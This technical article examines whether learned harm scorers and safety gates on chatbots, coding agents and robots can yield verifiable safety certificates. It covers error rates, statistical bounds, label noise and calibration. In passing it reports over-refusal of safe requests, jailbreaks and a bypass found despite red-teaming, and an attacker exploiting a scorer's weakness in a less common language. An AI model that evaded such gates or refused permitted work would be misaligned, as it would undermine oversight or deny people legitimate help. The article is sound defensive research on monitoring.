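# When a learned harm scorer can serve as a safety certificate

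## Scores, thresholds and certificates

A harm scorer is a learned function, usually a neural network, that gives each case a number. The case may be a message to a chatbot, a piece of generated text, a command that a software agent is about to run, or the position and speed of a robot. Higher numbers mean that harm is more likely. Setting a threshold turns the scorer into a gate that allows cases below the threshold and refuses the others.

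A safety certificate is a statement that a safety property holds over a stated set of cases, under stated assumptions, in a form that someone else can check. A scorer that did well in tests gives its operator a useful signal, but not a certificate. This gap matters more as companies let gates based on these scorers make decisions without human oversight. Statistics, control theory and research on the robustness of neural networks each have methods for closing part of the gap.

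### Where gates are in use

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic, describes one of the gates the company runs on conversations with its chatbots. This gate checks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A scorer that uses very little compute reads the chatbot's internal activations during every exchange. Only the exchanges it flags go to a second stage, which uses more compute and combines that kind of score with the score of a separate language model.

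Other gates check an agent's actions before it takes them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes one for the company's coding agent. Before the agent runs a shell command or fetches a web page, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and outputs "block" or "allow". The model shows no score, but its output can be wrong in the same two ways as a threshold on a score.

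*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) describes filters that check a robot's motor commands using a function of the robot's state. If the controller's command would violate a condition on that function, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest command that meets the condition, and sends that command instead.

### Two error rates

Write s(x) for the score of case x and t for the threshold, so that the gate allows x when s(x) < t. Then:

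- miss rate = P(s(X) < t, given that X is harmful)
- refusal rate = P(s(X) ≥ t, given that X is safe)

Many papers call these the false-negative and false-positive rates. Raising the threshold increases misses and reduces refusals, and lowering it does the opposite.

Suppose a service gets 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. If its gate misses 2% of the harmful requests and refuses 1% of the safe ones, then each day it allows 20 harmful requests and refuses 980 harmful and 9,990 safe ones. Only about 9% of the requests it refuses are harmful, and roughly one in 50,000 of the requests it allows is harmful. These rates all describe the same gate, so an operator who promises "2%" has to specify which group of requests it is a percentage of.

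Operators have often chosen thresholds to limit the refusal rate, without setting a limit on the miss rate. For the first version of Anthropic's chatbot gate, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the developers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attack prompts while refusals stayed under fixed limits. Cunningham and colleagues set some of their thresholds so that the gate refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first version.

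Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026 knowing that it would refuse almost all biology questions and pass them to a weaker model. Two months later, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a rewritten rulebook and a retrained scorer had cut those refusals by about 85%. A better scorer can reduce refusals without letting more harm through, which moving the threshold alone can't do.

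A gate is sound if every case it allows is safe, and complete if it allows every safe case. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that refuses everything is sound and one that allows everything is complete. Achieving both may be impossible. *CAGE* (2026) proposes a gate on agents' actions that must still work when its inputs shift by a limited amount, and proves that any sound gate of this kind must refuse safe cases close enough to the unsafe boundary.

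### Why a good test result is not a guarantee

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a gate gets right, is nearly useless when harm is rare. In the million-request example, the gate makes 10,010 errors and is 99.0% accurate. Allowing every request, including the harmful ones, would raise accuracy to 99.9%.

AUC is a better measure, but it is still not enough. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so it summarizes performance over all thresholds, while a gate uses only one. Two scorers with the same AUC can perform very differently at that threshold. Suppose scorer A puts 90% of harmful cases above all the safe ones and the other 10% below all of them. Its AUC is 0.90, but a gate using it must refuse every safe case to miss only 2% of harmful ones. Scorer B puts 10% of safe cases above all the harmful ones and the other 90%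 below them. Its AUC is also 0.90, but a gate using it can catch every harmful case while refusing only 10% of safe ones.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) had 23 language models score 97 ordinary task descriptions and 35 attack goals. Gemma-2-9B had an AUC of 0.813, but with its threshold set to keep misses under 10%, it missed 1% of the attack goals and refused 78% of the ordinary tasks. At a 5% target, the threshold-setting procedure refused everything for all 23 models, because half of the 35 attack goals is too small a sample to guarantee that miss rate.

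Suppose, then, that an operator reports the right number, the miss rate at the threshold actually in use. It is still a number about the cases in the test. Anthropic has measured the gate on its coding agent on several sets of dangerous actions, first in March 2026 and again for Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026):

| Dangerous cases | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Actions from employees' real sessions (March) | 52 | 17% |
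| Synthetic attempts to leak data (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in a study of paid testers (August) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company (August) | not stated | 12%, then 7% after changes to the gate |

The gate changed between March and August, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But the two March figures come from the same gate, and one is three times the other. The 17% is also uncertain because it is based on nine misses in 52, which is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic warns readers not to take the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, and that caution applies to the other rows too, because none of them is a random sample of the dangerous actions the agent will attempt.

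### What a certificate contains

A certificate has five parts. For the operator in the example, the property would be "the miss rate is at most 2%", together with a rule for which requests count as harmful. The set of cases might be all requests to this service over the next month. The assumptions would include that next month's requests resemble the ones in the sample, and that nobody is rewording requests to get under the threshold. The fourth part is the probability that the statement is false even though the assumptions hold, say 5% (for a mathematical proof it is zero). The fifth is a procedure that lets an outsider check the claim rather than take the operator's word for it.

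Much of the checking concerns what the operator fixed in advance. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a contract for certifying a gate from labelled data. Before anyone draws the sample, the operator must freeze the score function, the division of cases into reporting groups, the order in which to try thresholds, and the distribution that the sample comes from. An operator who adjusts the threshold after seeing the results breaks the contract, and the stated probability no longer applies.

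An outsider also needs to know that the gate in use is the one that passed. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a machine-readable record for this, with fields for the property, a description, the metric, its value, the context and the evidence. The evidence field holds a cryptographic hash of the model file, so checking the hash would reveal that a retrained model doesn't match the old record. Recording a test result in this format does not make it a guarantee, though. Zhao's example entry is a robustness score of 0.85 from a standard attack test.

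### Proofs, samples and searches

A worst-case certificate covers every case in its set. The barrier functions that Dawson and colleagues survey are certificates of this kind. If certain conditions hold at every state, a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. Such proofs need a property that can be stated exactly. Ray gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can enforce a daily cap on transfers without error because it only has to add up the amounts. Enforcing a rule against emailing private information to strangers requires judging whether a text contains private information, and a learned judge makes mistakes.

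Worst-case proofs about learned gates exist but are easy to misread. *CAGE* uses a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the score can change, to prove that the gate's verdict stays "allow" for every input within a fixed distance of the one it checked. This shows that the verdict is stable, not that it is correct. If the gate was wrong to allow the original input, the proof guarantees that it also allows every input within that distance. *CAGE* therefore distinguishes "gate certificates" from "policy certificates" and from measured error rates.

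A statistical certificate allows exceptions but bounds how common they are. Suppose the operator freezes the gate, draws 149 harmful requests at random from the traffic, and finds that the gate catches all of them. If the true miss rate were 2% or more, the probability of catching all 149 would be at most 0.98^149, just under 5%. The operator may then state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 2% for traffic like that sampled.

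Finding 149 harmful requests by random sampling means labelling about 149,000 requests, because only one in 1,000 is harmful. Searching among the refused requests would be quicker, but it would invalidate the result because all the misses are among the allowed ones. The gate in the example, whose true miss rate is exactly 2%, would pass this test about one time in twenty. A gate needs a true miss rate well below the promised limit to have a good chance of passing. Priye and colleagues calculate the number of examples needed for a slightly different error, the share of wrong answers among the cases a gate lets through, but the binomial arithmetic is the same. If the true error is 5% and the promised limit is 10%, 179 examples give an 80% chance of certification at 95% confidence. Certifying fifty groups at once takes 450 examples per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error is 9%.

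The failure probability of a statistical certificate is usually a bound on the chance that the procedure grants a certificate *and* the certificate is false. Someone who holds a certificate needs to know how likely it is to be false given that it was granted, and that probability can be much higher. If the bound is 10% and the procedure grants certificates only a fifth of the time, up to half of those it grants could be false. For this reason, the procedure in *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) returns the threshold, an estimate of how often it would certify, and an upper bound on the probability that a granted certificate is false.

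Testing that finds no failure provides neither a proof nor a bound, however extensive it is. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final gate that Cunningham and colleagues built, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions. The project's paid testers had also found none in an earlier version of the gate, but experts outside that programme then did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

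Fable 5's cybersecurity gate had a milder problem. Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of testing before the launch on 9 June 2026 had found no universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government had learned by 12 June that researchers at Amazon could get the model to list software vulnerabilities. Anthropic judged the bypass minor, and its retrained scorer now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The bypass was not universal, so the earlier test result was still true, but the testing had not covered this technique.

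OpenAI put more than 700,000 GPU hours into automated attacks on GPT-5.6, but hours of searching can't be converted into a probability that an attack will succeed. A count of attempts is also hard to use. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried 720 attacks on Anthropic's coding agent, and none succeeded. If the attacks were independent random draws, the success rate would be below 0.42% with 95% confidence. But they were 72 scenarios, each run ten times, and if only the scenarios count as independent, the bound is about 4%. The test gives no bound for attacks unlike those 72 scenarios.

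### What the promise of 2% depends on

Nine properties bear on whether the operator of the million-request service can promise a 2% miss rate both on the day of the test and afterwards. A fixed specification settles which requests count as harmful, and so what the 2% is a percentage of. Calibration means that among requests with a score of 0.3, three in ten are harmful. Coverage is a guaranteed probability that the gate flags the next harmful request, and conformal methods set thresholds to achieve it. Separability is the degree to which safe and harmful requests differ in the information the scorer receives, and it limits how few safe requests any gate can refuse at a 2% miss rate. If the score is smooth, the operator can learn something about nearby requests by checking one. Adversarial robustness means the verdict stays right when an attacker alters a request within stated limits. Validity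 under optimisation concerns whether the promise still holds once people or models start searching for harmful requests that score low, because the search changes which requests arrive. Invariance means that a system that starts in a safe set stays in it, however many steps it takes. Soundness means that every request the gate allows is safe, so the operator could promise no misses at all.

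## Specification and which cases count as harmful

A proven miss rate of 2% doesn't cover harm that the labelling rule leaves out or that the labellers overlooked. Rewriting the rule, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's biology gate, changes which requests count as harmful, so a certificate issued under the old rule doesn't carry over to the new one.

### What label errors do to a proven miss rate

Suppose the labels miss a share e of the truly harmful cases but never mark a safe case as harmful. Suppose also that the operator has proved that the gate misses at most a share d of the cases labelled harmful. A share 1 − e of true harm carries the label, and the gate misses at most d of that. The remaining share e carries no label, and the proof puts no limit on how much of it gets through. So:

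true miss rate ≤ d(1 − e) + e

With d = 1% and e = 5%, the bound is 0.95% + 5% = 5.95%. Most of it comes from the labels, so improving the gate until d = 0 would only lower it to 5%. An operator can't promise a 2% bound on true harm if the labels miss more than 2% of it.

How close a gate comes to this worst case depends on why the labels are wrong. If labellers made mistakes at random, the unlabelled cases look like the labelled ones, and the gate misses about d of them too. But if labellers consistently failed to label one kind of harm, a scorer trained on their labels learns to treat that kind as safe, and the gate may allow almost all of it.

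Wrongly labelling safe cases as harmful weakens the bound less. If a share f of the cases labelled harmful are actually safe, all the gate's misses might be among the truly harmful ones, so d becomes d/(1 − f). With f = 20%, the bound in the example rises from 5.95% to 6.19%. The larger problem is unnecessary refusals, because the operator is now requiring the gate to refuse safe cases.

Measuring e directly requires relabeling many requests. In the million-request service, labels with e = 5% would leave 50 harmful requests among the roughly 999,000 marked safe, so a reviewer would have to relabel about 20,000 requests marked safe to expect to find one that is harmful. Published figures therefore mostly come from small sets with a high proportion of harmful or hard cases, and they measure disagreement, which is only indirect evidence of error.

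### How often people and models disagree about harm

In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026), six students relabeled 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training harm scorers. Their labels differed from the originals on 27.5% of the prompts: 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. If the new labels are right, the original labels marked at least 17% of the harmful prompts in this set as safe. The researchers picked prompts to which an ensemble of scorers gave a harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65, so this figure does not estimate e for ordinary traffic. The new labels may also be wrong, since the students' agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

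Labelling a response harmful only when all raters agree can miss much of the harm. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harm to disabled people, raters disagreed on 143 of 525 model responses. A fifth rater judged 57 of the disputed responses harmful, which raised the harm rate from 17.5% among the agreed responses to 23.6% overall. Those rates imply that raters agreed on 67 harmful responses. If the fifth rater was right, a dataset that labelled only those 67 as harmful would have missed 57 of 124 harmful responses, or 46%.

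A scorer's apparent miss rate can also be too high, because some benign content is wrongly labeled harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) examined the cases that public benchmarks label harmful but its own harm scorer called safe, and judged 77% of them to be benign content with the wrong label, such as obvious hyperbole. The scorer's developers made these judgments themselves, so the figure may overstate the share of wrong labels.

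Models now do much of the labelling, and how much they agree depends heavily on the question they are asked. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six language models whether chatbot responses were safe. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compares a model's verdicts on counselling dialogues with those of two experts, and *MuPPET* (2026) compares a model's verdicts on privacy leaks with a person's.

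| Question | Source | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this response to a request about violence or other overt harm safe? | Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 92% | 0.60 |
| Is this response giving regulated advice or an automated decision safe? | Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 74% | −0.04 |
| Is this counselling dialogue harmful? | *MHSafeEval* | 78–87% | 0.33–0.39 |
| Does this response leak private information? | *MuPPET* | 94–96% | 0.87–0.92 |

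Raw agreement is misleading when one label dominates. Two raters who each label 95% of cases "safe" at random will agree on 90.5% of them on average. The last column corrects for this, using Krippendorff's alpha in the first two rows and Cohen's kappa in the others. On regulated advice, the six models agreed no better than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the responses unsafe because it applied the standard that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice at all. This is a disagreement about the specification, so reading the responses more carefully would not settle it.

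Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found that any two of five models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of responses about drugs and weapons. To study why people disagree, they used 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated. Some raters had misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user's message was harmful, when the question was about the model's reply. Others disagreed over points the policy didn't cover, such as whether changing the subject counts as a safe reply. Some disagreements looked like differences in values. In one case, college-educated raters objected when a model suggested tea for a cough, and raters with less education didn't.

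Clearer instructions can fix a misread task, and a longer rulebook can fill a gap. But when values differ, somebody has to choose which cases count as harmful, and the certificate then holds for that choice. The choice can affect many cases. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, raters were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". They disagree about whether those posts are harmful if the operator counts only hate speech as harmful, but not if the operator counts both.

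Consistent labels can also measure something other than harm. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training chatbots, marks which of two responses is safer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the preferred responses, and the model classified 82.2% of them as unsafe. A scorer trained to treat every preferred response as safe would therefore learn to allow harmful ones.

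*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) reports that image size predicts most of the safety labels in one part of the benchmark MSSBench. That part pairs a user's question with a photograph that makes the situation safe or dangerous. For example, a question about photographing trains might come with a view from above a rail yard or from the track. The dangerous photographs tend to be larger in pixels, and a rule that calls an image unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels gets 82.3% of the labels right, matching or beating six of the seven commercial models tested. The rule worked just as well on held-out cases, so a statistical certificate computed from this benchmark would be valid for a gate that used it, but worthless for photographs collected in a different way. On a corrected subset, the rule did no better than chance.

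### Rules a program can check

Research on certified robustness began with a property that is much easier to state. Given an image x that people agree is a stop sign, the classifier must give the same answer for every image within distance r of x. A program can check whether an image is within that distance by comparing pixel values. The label is also hardly in doubt, because when r is small the changes are too slight to turn a stop sign into anything else.

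"Harmful" has no formal definition. Whether a request for a chemical procedure is harmful depends on who is asking, what they already have and what they will do with the answer. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so there is no obvious radius around a text within which its label stays constant (the section on adversarial robustness discusses sets of altered texts). For an agent's actions, harm lies in the consequences, so a formal definition would also need a model of the world.

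Some safety rules avoid the problem because a program can check them. In the email and payments example, a program can check the transfer cap but not the rule about private information. A program can also check that the assistant sends nothing after the user revokes its access. Ray uses "certified" only relative to conditions fixed in advance, or for a bound on risk under stated statistical assumptions, and explicitly excludes "universal semantic safety".

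Ray proves that a gate that decides before each irreversible action can only enforce rules whose violations show up at a definite step, even if it has perfect answers about every condition. It can't enforce the rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because nothing has gone wrong yet at the moment of payment, and the gate can't take the payment back afterwards.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of AI agents and found that only seven state rules precise enough to verify. Another 49 give the agent no rules at all, and 19 give only goals with undefined key words, such as an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe". In one customer-service benchmark, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, a question about whether a sales lead is qualified, but to answer a nearly identical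 question in another task, so no fixed rule fits both labels.

When rules are precise, ordinary code can enforce many of them. Hong and colleagues examined 126 rules for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged that a program could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Most of these needed only a simple check, such as refusing to cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken. The other 33 rules concerned tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. The airline and in-car rules come from the few benchmarks that were already precise, and language models wrote the medical ones, so the 74% shouldn't be read as a share of harm in general.

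An operator can often replace a vague rule with a checkable one. The airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but a program can't tell what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this without error, but a customer who asks for money back gets nothing. Similarly, a cap on transfers blocks every payment above the cap but doesn't stop thefts below it. In the bound, a checkable rule can reduce d to zero, but everything the rule fails to describe is counted in e. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise notes that software enforcing formal policies on agents provides guarantees only if someone has supplied the right policy.

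Private data is a middle case, since parts of it look checkable. An email address has a recognisable format, but a nine-digit number could be almost anything. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) of Cisco wrote detailed definitions for 12 kinds of identifier and had a language model relabel two public benchmarks using them. In one benchmark, for five kinds of identifier, including passport and credit card numbers, 59% to 86% of the examples marked by either the original or the new labels were marked only by the original ones. One such example is "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which the benchmark labels as containing a passport number. The new definition requires some sign in the text that the number is from a passport.

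The new labels weren't simply stricter, since in the other benchmark they added many internet addresses hidden inside web links, which made up 29% of all the examples in that category. They also weren't always right. When two other language models reviewed a sample of the disputes over the five kinds, they agreed with the new labels only 68% and 72% of the time. An operator can therefore infer little about the miss rate for "private data" under one set of labels from a miss rate proved under the other.

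### Defining harm by examples

If nobody can write down what harm is, an alternative is to collect examples and call everything that resembles them harmful. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) make this idea verifiable in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. They trained three classifiers to detect harmful text, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier converts a text into a vector x of hundreds or thousands of numbers and computes a score σ(w·x + b), where w and b are learned weights and σ is an increasing function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

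The researchers ran 10,000 toxic examples through each classifier, collected the vectors, and drew a box around them, with its sides rotated to fit the data closely. The specification is that every point in the box must score above the threshold. Checking this takes a single calculation. Since σ is increasing, the lowest score in the box is at the point where w·x is lowest, and each coordinate can be minimised separately. If coordinate i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest value before applying σ is:

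z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If σ(z_min) exceeds the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. This check is exact, and its computation grows linearly with the number of coordinates.

All three classifiers failed because each box contained a point that scored below the threshold. Splitting the examples into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each didn't help, and neither did lowering the threshold to catch every toxic example in a test set.

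The researchers also tried a softer specification, a Gaussian mixture, which models the toxic vectors as a sum of bell-shaped distributions. Because the classifier's last step before σ is linear, they could calculate exactly what share of the fitted mixture scores above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, that share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

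| Classifier | Threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 toxic examples | Share of the mixture above the threshold | Toxic test examples caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | 55% | 86 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 90% | 85 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | 80% | 100 of 100 |

The counterexamples are less informative than they seem, because the single box encloses all 10,000 examples and every classifier scores at least one of them far below the threshold. The box was therefore bound to fail, and running the classifier on the examples would have shown this without any geometry. Kezins and colleagues cite these low scores as evidence that the holes are real, but the scores are real misses only if the labels are right, which is debatable. In one of the two low-scoring exchanges they print, the user's message is a list of sexist remarks and the model's reply is an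 unrelated comment about local news articles. Whether the classifier was wrong depends on whether the label applies to the message or the reply, and Oesterling and colleagues found the same confusion among human raters.

Even if every example had scored above the threshold, the box could still fail because it contains points that correspond to no text. Take two coordinates with weights 2 and −1, b = 0, and toxic examples at (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both examples have w·x = 2 and score 0.88. The upright box around them also has a corner at (1, 4), where w·x = −2 and the score is 0.12, although neither example is near that corner. Rotating the box fixes the problem in this case, but not in general. With hundreds of coordinates, most of a box contains no examples, and there is no way to turn a point back into a sentence to check whether anyone could write it.

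The mixture percentages have a different weakness, in that they describe the fitted curve rather than the texts. BERT caught 86% of the toxic test examples, but its mixture gives 55%. GPT-2's mixture gives a slightly better figure than its test result. The test set is small and the researchers used it to choose the thresholds, but that is unlikely to explain a 31-point gap. At the lower threshold of 0.13, BERT's figure rises to 100%, yet one of the known toxic examples scores 0.070 and would still get through. BERT also refuses 59 of the 100 safe test examples at that threshold.

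A more basic difficulty is that the proof covers only the classifier's last layer, so it doesn't guarantee where the earlier layers will put a new toxic text. *NLP Verification* (2024) describes this mismatch between geometric regions and the meaning of sentences, known in work on verifying language models as the "embedding gap". For Llama, a box built from 9,900 toxic examples contained only 23% of 100 new ones. If that box had passed the check, d would have been zero inside it and e about 77%, so the proof would have allowed a miss rate of up to 77% on toxic text of the same kind.

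A larger region doesn't solve this, because it also includes safe text. GPT-2's box contained 83% of the new toxic examples, but also between 44 and 65 of the 100 safe ones, depending on how one reads the study's precision figure. A classifier that met the specification for that box would have to refuse those safe examples too.

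## Calibration and reading a score as a probability

If a scorer is calibrated, an operator can read its scores as probabilities of harm under the chosen specification. Formally, for every value p that the score takes:

P(X is harmful, given that s(X) = p) = p

The usual measure of how far a scorer falls short of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort N labelled cases into bins by score. In each bin, take the gap between the average score and the share of harmful cases, and then average the gaps, weighting each by the number nₘ of cases in bin m:

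ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |share harmful in bin m − average score in bin m|

For example, if 800 cases have an average score of 0.05 and 10% of them are harmful, while 200 cases have an average score of 0.9 and 60% of them are harmful, the gaps between average score and harm rate are 0.05 and 0.3. The ECE is the average gap weighted by the share of cases, 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10.

Studies of chatbot gates usually measure the calibration of the gate's confidence in its verdict, which differs slightly from the calibration of its harm score. A score of 0.1 counts as "safe" with 90% confidence and a score of 0.9 as "harmful" with 90% confidence, so both go into the same bin, where their errors can cancel. If the "harmful" verdicts are always right and an equal number of "safe" verdicts are right 80% of the time, the bin is 90% accurate and shows no calibration error. Yet 20% of the cases that scored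 0.1 are harmful, twice what the score implies.

### Calibration without discrimination

A calibrated scorer may fail to separate harmful cases from safe ones. In the million-request service, a scorer that gives every request 0.001 is perfectly calibrated, because one request in 1,000 is harmful, but a gate built on it must allow every request or refuse every request. Conversely, a scorer that gives every safe request 0.2 and every harmful one 0.3 is poorly calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.2, but a gate with its threshold at 0.25 makes no mistakes.

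Real models can also be better calibrated yet miss more harmful items. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had general-purpose language models classify about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Among the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items, more than any other. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest ECE, 0.368, and refused 85% of the safe items.

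Hu also computed the ECE separately for harmful and safe items. Llama's was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on safe ones. These split figures mostly reflect which mistakes a model makes. Even the perfectly calibrated scorer that always answers 0.001 would have an ECE of 0.999 on harmful requests alone, because it is 99.9% confident that each one is safe.

### What calibrated scores bound

Calibration limits the share of harm among the requests that a gate allows. If the gate allows only scores below t, then:

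P(X is harmful, given that s(X) < t) = average score of the allowed requests < t

When a scorer is calibrated, a share p of the requests with score p is harmful, so the harmful share of allowed requests equals their average score. If the operator allows only requests that score below a threshold t, that average is also below t. With t = 0.01, the operator can promise that less than 1% of allowed requests are harmful.

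For the million-request service, that promise is worthless. Only 0.1% of all its requests are harmful, so a gate that allows everything keeps the promise with a miss rate of 100%. The following formula connects the two quantities:

miss rate = (harmful share of allowed requests) × (share of requests allowed) / (harmful share of all requests)

A 2% miss rate here means 20 harmful requests among 989,030 allowed ones, a share of about 0.00002. To guarantee that miss rate from the limit on allowed requests alone, the operator would have to set t at about 0.00002, not 0.02.

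Calibrated scores also let the operator estimate the miss rate without new labels. The sum of the scores of the allowed requests is the expected number of harmful requests among them, and the sum over all requests is the expected total. If the sums are 20 and 1,000, the estimated miss rate is 2%. But the estimate is accurate only if the lowest scores are well calibrated. If the scores of the allowed requests are too low by 0.001 on average, the first sum is short by 989 requests, nearly as many as all the harmful requests the service gets.

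A low ECE doesn't rule this out. In this service, a scorer that gives every request 0 has an ECE of 0.001 and misses all the harm. The operator could check the low scores directly, but would have to label about 150,000 randomly chosen allowed requests, and find none harmful, to show with 95% confidence that the harmful share is below 0.00002. Conformal methods, which the next section covers, instead set the threshold from labelled harmful cases.

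### How a calibrated average hides a dangerous group

Calibration is an average over all the requests with the same score. Take 10,000 requests that score 0.01, of which 100 are harmful, as they should be:

| Language of the request | Requests scoring 0.01 | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,500 | 19 | 0.2% |
| A less common language | 500 | 81 | 16.2% |
| Both | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

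The scorer is calibrated at this score overall, but it underestimates the risk for the less common language by a factor of 16. The average also depends on the mix of languages. If half the requests with this score were in the less common language, 8.2% of all requests with this score would be harmful. An attacker who noticed the weakness could shift the mix by switching languages.

Multicalibration is a stricter condition that excludes such cases. It requires calibration within every group G in a chosen collection:

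P(X is harmful, given that s(X) = p and X is in G) = p

Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the groups in the collection. These groups may overlap, so one request can belong to groups for its language, its topic and the length of its conversation. If the groups divide up the traffic, a multicalibrated scorer stays calibrated when their proportions change, provided that the requests within each group stay the same. In practice the condition allows a small tolerance, and the operator needs labelled cases for each group at each level of the score. With fifty groups and ten score bins, that means 500 combinations to check.

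### How well guard models are calibrated

The most detailed measurements come from Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, on 12 public benchmarks. As the confidence, they used the probability that the guard gave to its chosen label word, rescaled so that the two labels' probabilities added up to 1. The guards with the lowest and highest average ECE on each task were:

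| Guard | Task | Average ECE | Range across benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | prompts | 14.4% | 4.4–33.8% |
| Llama-Guard | prompts | 28.5% | 9.0–68.1% |
| MD-Judge | responses | 11.4% | 7.7–17.7% |
| HarmBench-Llama | responses | 28.0% | 15.1–52.5% |

The guard models were generally overconfident. On one set of prompts, WildGuard and two versions of Llama-Guard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, but were right less often than that.

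Calibration was worse on prompts that people or programs had rewritten to get past safeguards. WildGuard's ECE on these was 34.9%, although its F1 score was 92.8%. (F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flagged cases that are harmful.) An F1 that high for the harmful class means that at most 13% of the verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence accounts for at most 13 of the 35 points of ECE. The rest must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied, and lowering the guard's confidence on every verdict would increase the calibration error on those.

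Calibration also depended on which model wrote the response. Llama-Guard's ECE was 10.5% on Llama 2's responses and 49.4% on Solar's, and HarmBench-Mistral's was 3.0% on Qwen's and 30.1% on Solar's. An operator who replaces the chatbot behind a gate therefore can't assume that a given score still corresponds to the same probability of harm.

Later results are consistent with this. All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. Dedicated guards were better calibrated on the same items and refused fewer safe ones, but several missed more harm in categories outside their documented coverage. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 8.75% for its own guard, LLaDA-Guard, the lowest in its comparison. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable.

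Temperature scaling is the standard fix for overconfidence. It divides the difference between the two labels' log-probabilities by a constant T, fitted on labelled cases. The division leaves every verdict unchanged. When Hu fitted T on half the items and tested it on the other half, the ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Liu and colleagues fitted T on one benchmark and applied it to the others. No guard's average ECE changed by more than 3.3 points, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The two studies used different models, but their results suggest that the labelled cases have to resemble those the gate will handle.

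Benchmarks typically contain a much larger share of harmful requests than real traffic does. Suppose a scorer is calibrated on a half-harmful benchmark and then runs in the million-request service. If harmful and safe requests otherwise look the same in both, the odds of harm at each score fall by a factor of 999. A request that scores 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 on the benchmark but only a 0.9% chance of being harmful in the service. Here the score overstates the risk, but it can also understate it. If the scorer is calibrated for the service and an attack campaign then raises the harmful share from 0.1% to 5%, the odds rise by a factor of 53, and 35% of the requests that score 0.01 are harmful. In both cases, the miss rate stays the same if the threshold does, because it depends only on the scores of harmful requests.

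### Moving a threshold to a new setting

A threshold can fail in a new setting even if the scorer still ranks cases almost perfectly. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a probe, a simple linear scorer that reads a language model's internal activations. They trained it on activations from prompts asking the model whether a proposed action, such as publishing a software package, complied with a policy. They then applied the probe unchanged while the model was choosing its next action in the same kind of scenario.

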